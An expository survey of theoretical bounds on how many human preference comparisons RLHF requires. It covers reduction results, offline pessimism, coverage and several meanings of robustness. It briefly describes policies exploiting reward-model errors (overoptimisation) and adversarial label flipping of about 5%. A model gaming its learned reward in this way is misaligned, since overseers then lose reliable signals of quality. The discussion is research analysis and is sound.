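# Lower bounds on the human feedback needed for reinforcement learning, and the role of robustness

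## Comparisons, reward models and what a lower bound states

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In RLHF, people instead pick the better of two outputs, many times over, and an algorithm infers from their choices what the system should aim for. The method is best known for training large language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists uses in robotics, games and image generation.

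This approach is attractive because good reward functions are hard to write. Kaufmann and colleagues give the examples of a household robot, for which no one has a reward formula, and game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two behaviours than to demonstrate a good one. Two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced the idea in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. The present name came into use about a decade later, with language models.

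Human judgements take time and money to collect, so it matters how many of them RLHF needs. Theorists study this through lower bounds, which are theorems that no algorithm can find a good policy from fewer than a stated number of comparisons or interactions. Two published results seem to conflict, but both can be correct because they rest on different assumptions and count different things. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that, for a wide range of preference models, learning from comparisons is little or no harder than learning from observed rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guarantee for one RLHF algorithm with a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

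### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The standard pipeline has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe from a statistician's point of view. A developer starts from a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people. The result is the base policy. (A policy, in general, is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model it is the probability π(y | x) of giving answer y to prompt x.)

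The developer then samples answers and asks annotators to compare them. One record in PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on several models, has a prompt about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. That preference is a single bit, which doesn't record how much better the answer was or whether the annotator chose it for the name or the caveat.

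A reward model turns many such bits into scores. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a part that produces one number r(x, y), and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The number of features, d, appears in many of the theorems. In the models that Liu and colleagues tabulate, it ranges from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

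In the last stage the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

the expected reward minus a penalty of weight β. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. Since the reward model is imperfect, an unpenalised policy tends to drift towards outputs that score well only because the model misjudges them; the penalty holds it near the base policy, and it can also change how fast the number of required samples grows.

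The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its probability under the base policy, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A lower bound still applies to this method because the theorem covers every algorithm that works from the same data.

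### The task and the annotator as mathematics

The usual formal model of the task is the Markov decision process. It has S states, A actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a), which Chen and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. In the episodic version, each attempt has a horizon of H steps. In the discounted version, the process never ends, but a reward t steps away counts only γ^t as much, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), then takes the place of H; with γ = 0.99 it equals 100. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted where γ applies. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable.

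Many analyses of language models treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. This one-step case is a contextual bandit. The system receives a context, takes one action and earns one reward, and its action does not affect which context arrives next. This simplification suits single questions better than long conversations or robot tasks, where people compare whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up an episode.

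The annotator needs a model too. Wang and colleagues use a comparison oracle, which takes two trajectories and prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)). The link function σ converts a reward gap into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and remains the most common choice, it is the logistic function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a gap of zero, each output is equally likely to win. The better output wins 55% of the time with a gap of 0.2, 73% with a gap of 1, and 88% with a gap of 2. Theorems often use the reward range R, the largest possible gap between two outputs, and the link slope α, the smallest derivative of σ over the possible gaps. Where the slope is small, a change in reward hardly alters the answers.

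The oracle's responses depend only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward. This doesn't matter here, because the best policy doesn't depend on that level either. Wang and colleagues impose a more consequential restriction by letting the algorithm ask only about trajectories it has generated, so its possible queries depend on what it can sample. Their reason is that people may find it difficult to compare artificial material such as random pixels.

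All of this idealises people considerably. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay that sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of learning goals from data, observes that RLHF assumes labels reflect an underlying reward up to one particular kind of noise. It argues that any such assumption about human psychology will be somewhat wrong, so it matters a great deal how quickly a method degrades as the assumption fails.

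### Samples, queries, coverage and regret

Wang and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of interactions with the environment and query complexity as the number of calls to human evaluators. The two can differ widely, since a simulated robot might take a million steps while people are paid to judge a few hundred clips. But when the only data are a fixed set of labelled pairs, each data point is one comparison, so the two counts are equal.

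Learning with known rewards provides a benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, finding an ε-optimal policy in a discounted Markov decision process, with a simulator that can try any action in any state, requires about

S · A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε quadruples the figure, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by eight. There are no comparisons in this formula, because the learner already has the reward function. When the rewards are hidden there are two things to find out: whether the number of interactions goes up, and how many comparisons come on top.

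The source of the data matters as well. With a simulator, the system can freely choose what to try. In online learning it has to reach a situation by its own actions before it can learn about it, and in offline learning it has only a fixed dataset. Much of the difficulty offline lies in coverage, which compares how often a good policy produces an output with how often the data source does. A common measure is the largest value of the ratio π(y | x)/π_data(y | x), where a large value means poor coverage. Suppose the best answer to a prompt turns up once in a thousand samples from the base policy. A policy that always gives this answer has a ratio of 1,000, and a dataset of 500 sampled pairs contains the answer once on average. Online results can also involve such a ratio. The bound with the exponential factor also grows with the square root of the ratio between a policy used for calibration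 and the base policy.

Regret is the total reward that the best policy would have earned over T rounds, minus what the algorithm earned while learning. It includes the shortfall from every poor output, whereas sample complexity concerns only the quality of the final policy. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T and drops below ε after roughly 1/ε² rounds, so under suitable conditions a bound on regret yields a bound on samples.

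### What a minimax lower bound claims

A lower bound states that, for a given class of problems and a given number n, every algorithm that uses fewer than n comparisons fails, with at least a given probability, on at least one problem in the class. The proof must cover all possible algorithms, including those that nobody has invented, whereas to prove an upper bound, it is enough to show how well one algorithm performs.

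The hard problem may differ from one algorithm to another. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs answer A does perfectly on any problem where A is best. A theorem therefore can't establish that this algorithm fails on every problem, only that it and every other algorithm with as little data each fail on at least one.

A minimax bound concerns the hardest problem in a class, so it doesn't show how hard a typical one is. The hardest problem may be one that was constructed for the proof and that nobody would meet in practice. The bound also depends on the choice of class. The worst case over a large class is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it, so a lower bound for a few hand-picked problems holds for the whole class. *Lecture 27*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, begins the standard proofs with this step. Narrowing the class can't make the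 task harder. Someone who assumes that every reward gap exceeds some minimum, or that rewards are linear in known features, may therefore need far fewer comparisons than a lower bound for a broader class would suggest, without contradicting that bound.

One lower bound that Chen and colleagues state, for Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions, has a leading constant below 1/94,000. Such a theorem establishes how the number of samples required scales with ε or the horizon, but the literal count may be far too low. The bounds in this literature are at least mostly non-asymptotic, so they hold at a stated finite number of samples. Older analyses let the data grow without limit while S, A and the horizon stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues object that this can hide the dependence on the quantities that are large in modern applications.

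One motive for studying lower bounds is safety. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* expresses doubt that purely empirical methods can provide adequate assurance for very powerful systems, and calls for quantitative guarantees that follow from explicit, auditable assumptions. With fewer labels than a lower bound requires, no method can offer such a guarantee for the whole class.

### Two problems with nearly the same data

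Most of these proofs rely on the fact that no algorithm can do well on two problems that require different policies but generate nearly the same data. The simplest version is the two-point method, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. In problem 0, A earns 0.2 more reward than B. In problem 1, B earns 0.2 more than A. A policy that gives answer A with probability q falls short of the best policy by 0.2(1 − q) in problem 0 and by 0.2q in problem 1. These shortfalls add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. If ε is below 0.1, no policy can be within ε of the best in both problems, and the answer that an ε-optimal policy gives more often shows which problem it was learned from. Learning a good policy is therefore at least as hard as telling the two problems apart.

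Next, measure how different the data are. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins a comparison with probability 0.5498 in problem 0 and 0.4502 in problem 1. For yes/no outcomes with probabilities p and q, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which here comes to 0.0199. Divergences of independent observations add, so n comparisons have a total divergence of K = 0.0199n.

It remains to convert divergence into error. By a lemma in Chen and colleagues, any procedure that guesses which of two problems generated the data has a worst-case error probability of at least

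max{ ¼ e^(−K), ½ (1 − √(K/2)) }.

With no data, K is zero and the bound is one half, the error rate of a coin toss. For the error to fall to 5%, K must be at least 1.61 under the exponential expression and 1.62 under the square-root expression. Dividing either value by 0.0199 gives about 81 comparisons.

The natural way to find the better of two answers is to ask for the same comparison n times and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−2n(p − ½)²), where p is the better answer's chance of winning each comparison. With p = 0.5498, 604 comparisons are enough to bring this bound below 5%.

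| Reward gap | Better answer wins | KL divergence per comparison | Lower bound for 5% error | Majority vote suffices with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.0790 | about 20 | 154 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.0199 | about 81 | 604 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0050 | about 323 | 2,401 |

For a symmetric pair of problems like this one, majority vote is the best possible test. By a normal approximation, it needs about 270 comparisons, which lies between the lower bound of 81 and the upper bound of 604. Both bounds grow at the right rate as the gap shrinks. For a small gap Δ, the divergence per comparison is close to Δ²/2, so halving the gap roughly quadruples both bounds. The argument needs a gap only slightly larger than 2ε, which is why the factor 1/ε² appears in so many of the theorems.

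The same example shows how far a worst case can lie from an easy one. If the gap were 2 instead of 0.2, a majority of three comparisons would already be right more than 95% of the time. (Large gaps bring a difficulty of their own, since the answers saturate near 100% and reveal little about the gap's exact size.)

One can also fix the amount of data, n, and ask how close together the problems can be. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and motivate preference annotators, the probability of a yes is (1 + cη)/2, where c is a constant and η is the parameter to estimate. The proof compares η = 0 with η = 1/(c√n). As n grows, these two problems get closer at a rate that keeps the total divergence near one half, so no estimator can have a worst-case average error much below 0.15/(c√n). Quadrupling the data only halves this lower bound.

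So far the comparisons have been independent and their number fixed in advance. An algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers requires another identity, which *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023), a paper on computing with unreliable queries, includes among its tools. The total divergence is the sum, over all possible questions, of the expected number of times the algorithm asks each question multiplied by the divergence of a single answer to it. Choosing adaptively can therefore reduce the total number of questions only by asking more often the ones whose answers differ most between the two problems. With two answers to compare, there is only one possible question, so the algorithm still needs about 81 comparisons in expectation.

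Two problems are too few to show how the amount of data needed grows with the number of unknowns. *Lecture 24*, from the Indian Institute of Science, illustrates this by estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution from m observations. The smallest achievable worst-case squared error is exactly d/m, but the two-point method misses the correct dependence on d. Fano's method uses many problems and shows that the error stays large until the divergence is of order log M, where M is roughly the number of problems. The number of well-separated problems can grow exponentially with d, so log M grows in proportion to d and the bound depends on the dimension.

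### Four meanings of "robust"

Authors in this field use the word "robust" for four different properties, and a bound for one of them need not hold for another.

Wang and colleagues use "robustness" to mean tolerance of small reward errors. An algorithm is g(ε)-robust if it still returns an ε-optimal policy, with high probability, when the reward of every trajectory is off by up to g(ε). Rewards inferred from comparisons always contain some error, so this tolerance determines how accurately an algorithm must infer them. In the example with a gap of 0.2, errors below 0.1 on each answer do not change the ranking, but larger ones can reverse it.

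Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is concerned with a policy's performance in the worst-case environment. For example, a robot trained in a simulator will meet slightly different physics outside it. The transition probabilities can lie anywhere within a distance ρ of the training environment's, a region called the uncertainty set, and each policy is assigned the lowest value it attains there. The data still come from the training environment, and only the standard the policy has to meet changes. The two-answer example has no counterpart to this, because a one-step problem has no transitions to perturb.

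An uncertainty set can instead surround the distribution of prompts or of people's preferences. The policy must then perform well when users ask different questions from those in the training data, or want different things from what the annotators wanted. Suppose the policy must serve a group that writes a tenth of the prompts and whose preferences are unrelated to anyone else's. If the gap between answers is 0.2 for this group, the 81 comparisons must all come from within it, which requires about 810 comparisons drawn at random.

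Tolerance of wrong labels is a separate property. The objective is unchanged, but some labels are wrong because annotators misread the question, click at random or lie. If annotators reverse one answer in ten at random, the better answer's share of the votes in the worked example falls from 55% to 54%, and the lower bound rises from about 81 comparisons to about 126. An adversary who can choose which labels to change needs to change only about 5% of them to make the vote even, and then the two answers can't be told apart however many comparisons are collected.

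## The case that comparisons cost little more than rewards

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons takes only slightly more data than learning from rewards, even though a comparison carries less information because it shows which of two trajectories is better but not the reward of either. An RLHF system has to learn how its environment behaves and what people want, and only the second requires human judgement. If the reward function is much simpler than the environment, the system can learn it from relatively few human comparisons while exploring exactly as it would if it could see the rewards.

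The proof is a reduction, which turns an existing algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning into one for RLHF. The reduction has to avoid the problems of two simpler methods. One is to ask people to judge every trajectory the algorithm generates. This adds no interactions with the environment, but the human workload grows in proportion to the number of interactions, and training has to pause for answers at every iteration. The other is to learn the whole reward function before training. Without a good initial dataset, this requires exploring everywhere the reward might matter, which is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

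### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues place a component called the preference-to-reward interface (P2R) between the learning algorithm and the annotators. The algorithm runs as usual, except that P2R estimates the rewards it would have observed. P2R starts with a class of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and a reference trajectory τ₀ generated by a random policy. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R proceeds as follows.

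1. If τ already has a label, P2R returns the same label again.
2. Otherwise P2R computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every candidate r that is still in play. If all these values lie within 2ε₀ of each other, where ε₀ is a chosen accuracy, it returns one of them and nobody has to answer anything.
3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R applies the link function in reverse to the share of comparisons that τ won. Under Bradley–Terry, a share of 73% gives a label of about 1.
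4. P2R then drops every candidate whose predictions lie too far, in total squared error, from the labels that people have provided so far.

Each label is a gap measured from τ₀, so it differs from the true reward only by a harmless constant.

Suppose a delivery robot earns an unknown amount for each parcel and loses an unknown amount for each collision, and that it delivers nothing and hits nothing in the reference trajectory. Once people have judged one trajectory with a delivery and another with a collision, both amounts are roughly known, and P2R can calculate the rewards of most later trajectories from them. If each trajectory's reward were unrelated to the others, people would have to judge every trajectory.

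### How many trajectories people have to judge

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, makes this difference precise. It measures how many times a learner can be surprised while identifying a function from a known class. At accuracy ε, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the function's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next one. Formally, there must be a single ε′ ≥ ε such that, for each input in the sequence, the class contains two functions that differ by at least ε′ on that input but whose squared differences on all the earlier inputs sum to at most ε′².

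If rewards are linear in d known features, the eluder dimension of the reward class, d_R, is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. For a table with a separate reward for each state and action, it is about SA. P2R asks people to judge a trajectory only when two surviving candidates disagree about it. At least one of the two must then be wrong by ε₀ or more, even though it fits the earlier labels. The trajectories that people judge therefore form a sequence of the kind just defined, so there are at most d_R of them.

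(Strictly, d_R belongs to the class with an arbitrary constant added to each function, since comparisons reveal only differences. For linear rewards, this amounts to one more feature. For an arbitrary class of dimension d, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove is of order H·d^1.5/ε, which could make the final number of comparisons far larger.)

Labeling each of these trajectories takes many comparisons. The share of wins in m comparisons differs from the true win probability by about 1/√m, and dividing by the link slope α converts this into an error in reward. P2R checks its candidates against d_R labels, and the errors in those labels accumulate, so the proof requires each error to be at most about ε₀/√d_R. This takes roughly d_R/(α²ε₀²) comparisons per trajectory, or d_R²/(α²ε₀²) in total.

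### How much reward error an algorithm can absorb

P2R's labels are approximate: with high probability, each is within 2ε₀ of the true gap, and a smaller ε₀ requires more comparisons. An algorithm that succeeds with exact rewards might fail with slightly wrong ones, and the reduction would then have no guarantee. Wang and colleagues therefore require a g(ε)-robust algorithm, one that still finds an ε-optimal policy when rewards are off by up to g(ε). The algorithm does so with probability at least 1 − δ using C(ε, δ) samples.

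Setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2 gives their Theorem 4. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, a g(ε)-robust algorithm combined with P2R finds an ε-optimal policy using

C(ε, δ) interactions and about d_R² / (α² g(ε)²) comparisons,

up to constants and logarithms in the second count. The first count is what the algorithm needs when it can see the rewards. The theorem also presupposes a known link function with slope at least α > 0; Wang and colleagues prove that without this, even exact comparison probabilities may leave the best policy undetermined. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which extends this line of work to feedback with four possible answers, accordingly describes the reduction as holding "under suitable conditions".

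Tabular algorithms, which keep a separate estimate for every state and action, tolerate reward errors of order ε/H. If each step's reward is off by at most ε/(4H), the total reward over H steps is off by at most ε/4 for any policy. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best according to the wrong rewards. Those rewards may undervalue the truly best policy by ε/4 and overvalue the chosen one by ε/4, so the true shortfall is at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε. This works for every tabular algorithm because a table can represent any rewards, including wrong ones. It may not work for an algorithm that assumes linear rewards, because there may be no linear function that fits the errors.

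Wang and colleagues describe this tolerance as free, which is true up to a constant factor. Aiming for ε/2 instead of ε multiplies a sample complexity of order 1/ε² by four.

The tolerance varies between algorithms, and the number of comparisons varies with its inverse square.

| Underlying algorithm | Episodes | Tolerance g(ε) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF (tabular) | H³SA/ε² | ε/H | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
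| GOLF (N candidate value functions) | d_BE·H⁴·ln N/ε² | ε/(H√d_BE) | d_BE·d_R²·H²/(α²ε²) |
| Any algorithm, with rounded rewards | C | 1/C | d_R²·C²/α² |

UCBVI-BF, by Azar and colleagues, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. GOLF, by Jin and colleagues, handles environments too large to represent in a table. The Bellman-eluder dimension, d_BE, is a related measure of how hard such an environment is to explore.

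The last row gives a fallback for algorithms whose tolerance nobody has worked out. The fallback replaces each reward with either +2H or −2H at random, with odds chosen so that the average equals the original reward. A small error in the reward then shifts the odds only slightly. If the errors stay below 1/C, the probability of any sequence of C outcomes changes by a factor of at most e, so the chance of failure at most triples. The number of interactions hardly changes, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of that number. Wang and colleagues' statement that human queries do not scale with the sample complexity therefore depends on the algorithm having a good tolerance of its own.

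### A small problem in numbers

Take an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, and let ε be 0.1. People compare single state-action pairs by their immediate rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap is 1, where the Bradley–Terry slope is 0.197. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the tabular bounds are

5³ · 10 · 4 / 0.1² = 500,000 episodes

and

5² · 10² · 4² / (0.197² · 0.1²) ≈ 103 million comparisons.

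That is about 200 comparisons for every episode. In general, the ratio of the comparison bound to the episode bound is SA/(α²H), so comparisons outnumber episodes whenever SA/α² is larger than H. In this example, episodes would have to last more than 1,000 steps to outnumber comparisons. The claim of no overhead is about interactions with the environment, but a developer who runs episodes in a simulator and pays annotators by the answer would care much more about the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues state their slope condition for gaps of up to H, which allows for comparing whole trajectories. At a gap of 5, the slope is only 0.0066, and the number of comparisons given by the same formula rises to about 90 billion.

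The view looks much stronger in a large environment with a simple reward. If there are 10,000 states, the reward is linear in 10 features and everything else is as in the first calculation, the bounds are 500 million episodes and about 6.5 million comparisons, so people answer roughly one question for every 77 episodes.

### Which of these numbers are necessary

All of these figures are upper bounds. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves a matching lower bound for the number of episodes. When transition probabilities may change from step to step, every algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes on some problem.

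In their hard problems, the agent starts in a waiting state and decides when to leave it. It then walks down a tree of states to a leaf, where its action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. The chances are even, except that one action, at one leaf and at one moment, makes the good state slightly more likely. There are about HSA combinations of moment, leaf and action. Reaching the good state is worth about H, so the agent must detect an advantage of about ε/H in probability. This takes about H²/ε² attempts at each combination, or about H³SA/ε² in total.

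The rewards are the same in all of these problems, so comparisons can't help to tell them apart, and neither can seeing the rewards. The lower bound therefore holds for RLHF as well, and the reduction's number of episodes is the best possible up to constants and logarithms. (If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the lower bound falls to H²SA/ε².)

Wang and colleagues prove no such bound for the comparisons, and in the tabular case the factor S²A² is larger than necessary. There are only SA state-action pairs, and annotators can compare each one with the reference until its own label is accurate to ε/(4H). This takes about H²/(α²ε²) comparisons per pair, or H²SA/(α²ε²) in total. For the ten-state problem, the total is 2.6 million comparisons instead of 103 million, but still five times the number of episodes.

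The number of comparisons is hard to reduce much further. Suppose the next state never depends on the action, and in each state one action is better than the rest by a few times ε/H. The number of comparisons needed to find the better of two answers is proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them, and the learner must do the equivalent for A actions in most of the S states. This suggests a minimum of order H²SA/ε², so the main remaining discrepancy is the factor 1/α².

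Lower bounds also exist for preferences that are linear in known features. For this case, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Human-in-the-loop* that their algorithm's regret is nearly the smallest possible. Their learner runs two policies in each episode and receives one comparison of the results, so the number of comparisons equals the number of episodes and the bound doesn't distinguish which is the bottleneck. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows M independent labels on each pair. Even if every label comes from the correct preference model, worst-case regret over K episodes is then at least of order √(dHK/M), where d is the dimension of the problem. For the average regret per episode to fall to ε, K must be at least about dH/(Mε²). The total number of labels, MK, must therefore be at least about dH/ε² for any M, so extra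 labels per episode may reduce the number of episodes needed but not the total number of labels.

Wang and colleagues concede that P2R can require many queries. For rewards that depend on whole trajectories, combining it with a model-based algorithm called OMLE gives a query count that is cubic in d_R, which they attribute to treating OMLE as a black box. Their modified version, P-OMLE, fits the rewards directly to the comparisons, and its query count is linear in d_R, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. But P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round, so the number of comparisons also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn. It therefore no longer separates learning the environment from learning the reward, and the argument that few comparisons are needed depends on that separation.

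### Collecting the trajectories first

P2R needs people to be available during training, which may have to stop for their answers up to d_R times. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by gathering all the trajectories before anyone labels them. The method is reward-agnostic, meaning that the choice of trajectories doesn't depend on the reward, but it assumes that the reward is linear in d known features.

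Their algorithm, REGIME, first explores the environment without any rewards and builds a model of the transitions, which it uses to estimate each policy's average features. It then repeatedly selects the two policies whose features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs have covered least, and runs both to obtain a pair of trajectories. After people label all the pairs in one batch, REGIME fits the reward weights to their answers by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for those weights. The same trajectories can be reused to learn another reward on the same features.

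Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) that alternates between exploring and asking. If one leaves out the horizon and the size of the features, both need about

(S²A·d + d²/α²) / ε²

pairs of trajectories. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm needs a human label for each pair, whereas REGIME needs only d²/(α²ε²) labels, a number that depends on the reward class and the link function but not on the transitions. In the environment with 10,000 states, 4 actions and 10 features, S²A·d is 4 billion and d²/α² is about 2,600, so almost all of the labelling disappears. The saving is smaller when every state-action pair has its own reward. Then d equals SA, and the first term is the larger one only if S exceeds 1/α², which is about 26 for gaps of up to 1.

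P2R's label count has the same form and also does not depend on the transitions, so REGIME's main advantage is that people can answer all at once and in parallel. REGIME needs more interaction with the environment, since S²A·d replaces SA. Wang and colleagues expected this overhead from learning the reward first. Developers who can easily run many simulations may well accept it.

Neither method works well when α is small. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons of single actions, in which the annotator judges which action would lead to more reward if the system acted optimally from then on. The gaps in reward between single actions are usually much smaller than those between whole trajectories, so the slope is larger and the bound on the number of labels is lower. However, the annotator needs a good idea of what optimal behaviour looks like.

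### Batches and rankings

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, similarly conclude, without estimating rewards, that RLHF is "not significantly harder than classic RL" in sample complexity. In their comparison of algorithms, Q-learning combined with P2R needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² episodes, the same as Q-learning with visible rewards. Their own algorithm, BSAD, works backwards from the last step of the episode and, in each state, compares actions with each other until one is clearly best. Its bound grows with A³, while a comparable bound for ordinary reinforcement learning grows with A.

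BSAD relies on batched comparisons. The annotator looks at M trajectories for each of two actions and is assumed to pick the set with the higher average reward without error. Batches are needed because outcomes are random. In a version of Zhang and colleagues' example, one action earns 100 with probability 1% and 0.9 otherwise, while another always earns 1. The first action earns about 1.9 on average but loses 99% of single comparisons. It wins when the batches are large enough, but the annotator then does more work than the number of queries suggests. BSAD records one answer for every 2M episodes that reach a given state, and someone has to assess material from all of them, so the amount people have to read still grows with the number of episodes.

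Rankings can also provide more information per query. Wang and colleagues extend P2R to annotators who rank K trajectories according to the Plackett–Luce model. The annotator picks the best trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its (scaled) reward, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Disjoint pairs within a ranking then behave like independent comparisons. P2R can therefore present K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ and obtain K/2 comparisons from one ranking, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of order min{K, m}.

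Wang and colleagues write that this saving might be an artefact of the model, because the same person is unlikely to rank many copies of two items independently. The same doubt applies to ordinary comparisons, since P2R always relies on m independent answers to the same question. In the ten-state problem, the general bound implies about 2.6 million answers for each of the 40 state-action pairs. If an annotator gives the same answer every time, repeating the question reveals nothing about the size of the gap. The answers would have to come from many people whose disagreements follow the assumed link function.

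## The case that comparisons are costly when the data are fixed

P2R and REGIME both decide which trajectories people will compare. Often a learner has no such choice, because someone has already sampled the answers and collected the labels, and it has to find a policy from that file alone. Two things can then go wrong. The policy can stay bad however many comparisons of the same kind arrive, and in tasks with many steps the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. (Sampling fresh answers from the current policy can help, but a fixed dataset rules that out.)

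### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start with one-step problems and Bradley–Terry annotators. The reward of answer a to prompt s is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ lists d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small regularisation term, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

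‖θ̂ − θ‖_D ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (α² n) ),

where C is a constant and α is the link slope.

The squared norm on the left is the average squared error in the predicted reward gap over the n compared pairs. The estimate is therefore accurate for pairs like those in the dataset, but the theorem guarantees nothing about other pairs. A greedy policy, which gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, may choose an answer whose reward the data hardly constrain.

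Zhu and colleagues show the consequences with a single prompt, four answers and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All the comparisons but one are between a₁ and a₂, and the last is between a₂ and a₃. The best answer, a₄, never appears in the data, but its lead over a₃ is θ₂. This is also the lead of a₁ over a₂, so the data give a good estimate of it. The estimate of θ₁ depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₂ is worse by 1, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, a larger θ₁ always fits the data better, so the estimate rises until it reaches the algorithm's limit on the length of θ. With a limit of 2, θ̂₁ is about 1.4 instead of −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁, which is worse than a₄ by 1.

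With large n the expected shortfall is therefore about 0.27, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. The published theorem guarantees at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although its proof assumes n above 500. θ̂ still converges in the data's norm. The error of 2.4 in θ₁ affects only one comparison in n, so with 1,000 comparisons it adds less than 0.006 to the mean squared error. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons. They connect it with overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward model continues. Gao and colleagues documented this effect in 2022.

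### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

The remedy is to make the learner pessimistic. It keeps every θ within the error bound of θ̂, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. For linear rewards, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated value. The penalty is the error bound times a coverage coefficient Λ, which is large when the policy's answers have features that rarely differ between the compared answers.

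In the example, Λ is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁. The error bound shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty on a₄ vanishes while the penalty on a₁ stays the same size. With few comparisons, the pessimistic policy might choose a₃, which loses only 0.1. The policy's shortfall shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner has to measure each answer against a reference. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all the features and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. P2R uses a reference trajectory for the same purpose.

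Their upper bound on the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is of order

Λ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (α² n) ),

where Λ now refers to the best policy only. The data need not cover any other policy. They also prove a lower bound. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², every algorithm has a shortfall of order Λ√(d/n) or more on some problem whose best policy has coverage coefficient at most Λ. An ε-optimal policy therefore requires about Λ²d/ε² comparisons. With Λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, and constants left out, this is about 307,000 comparisons for the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 and 4.9 million for the 12,288 features of GPT-3.

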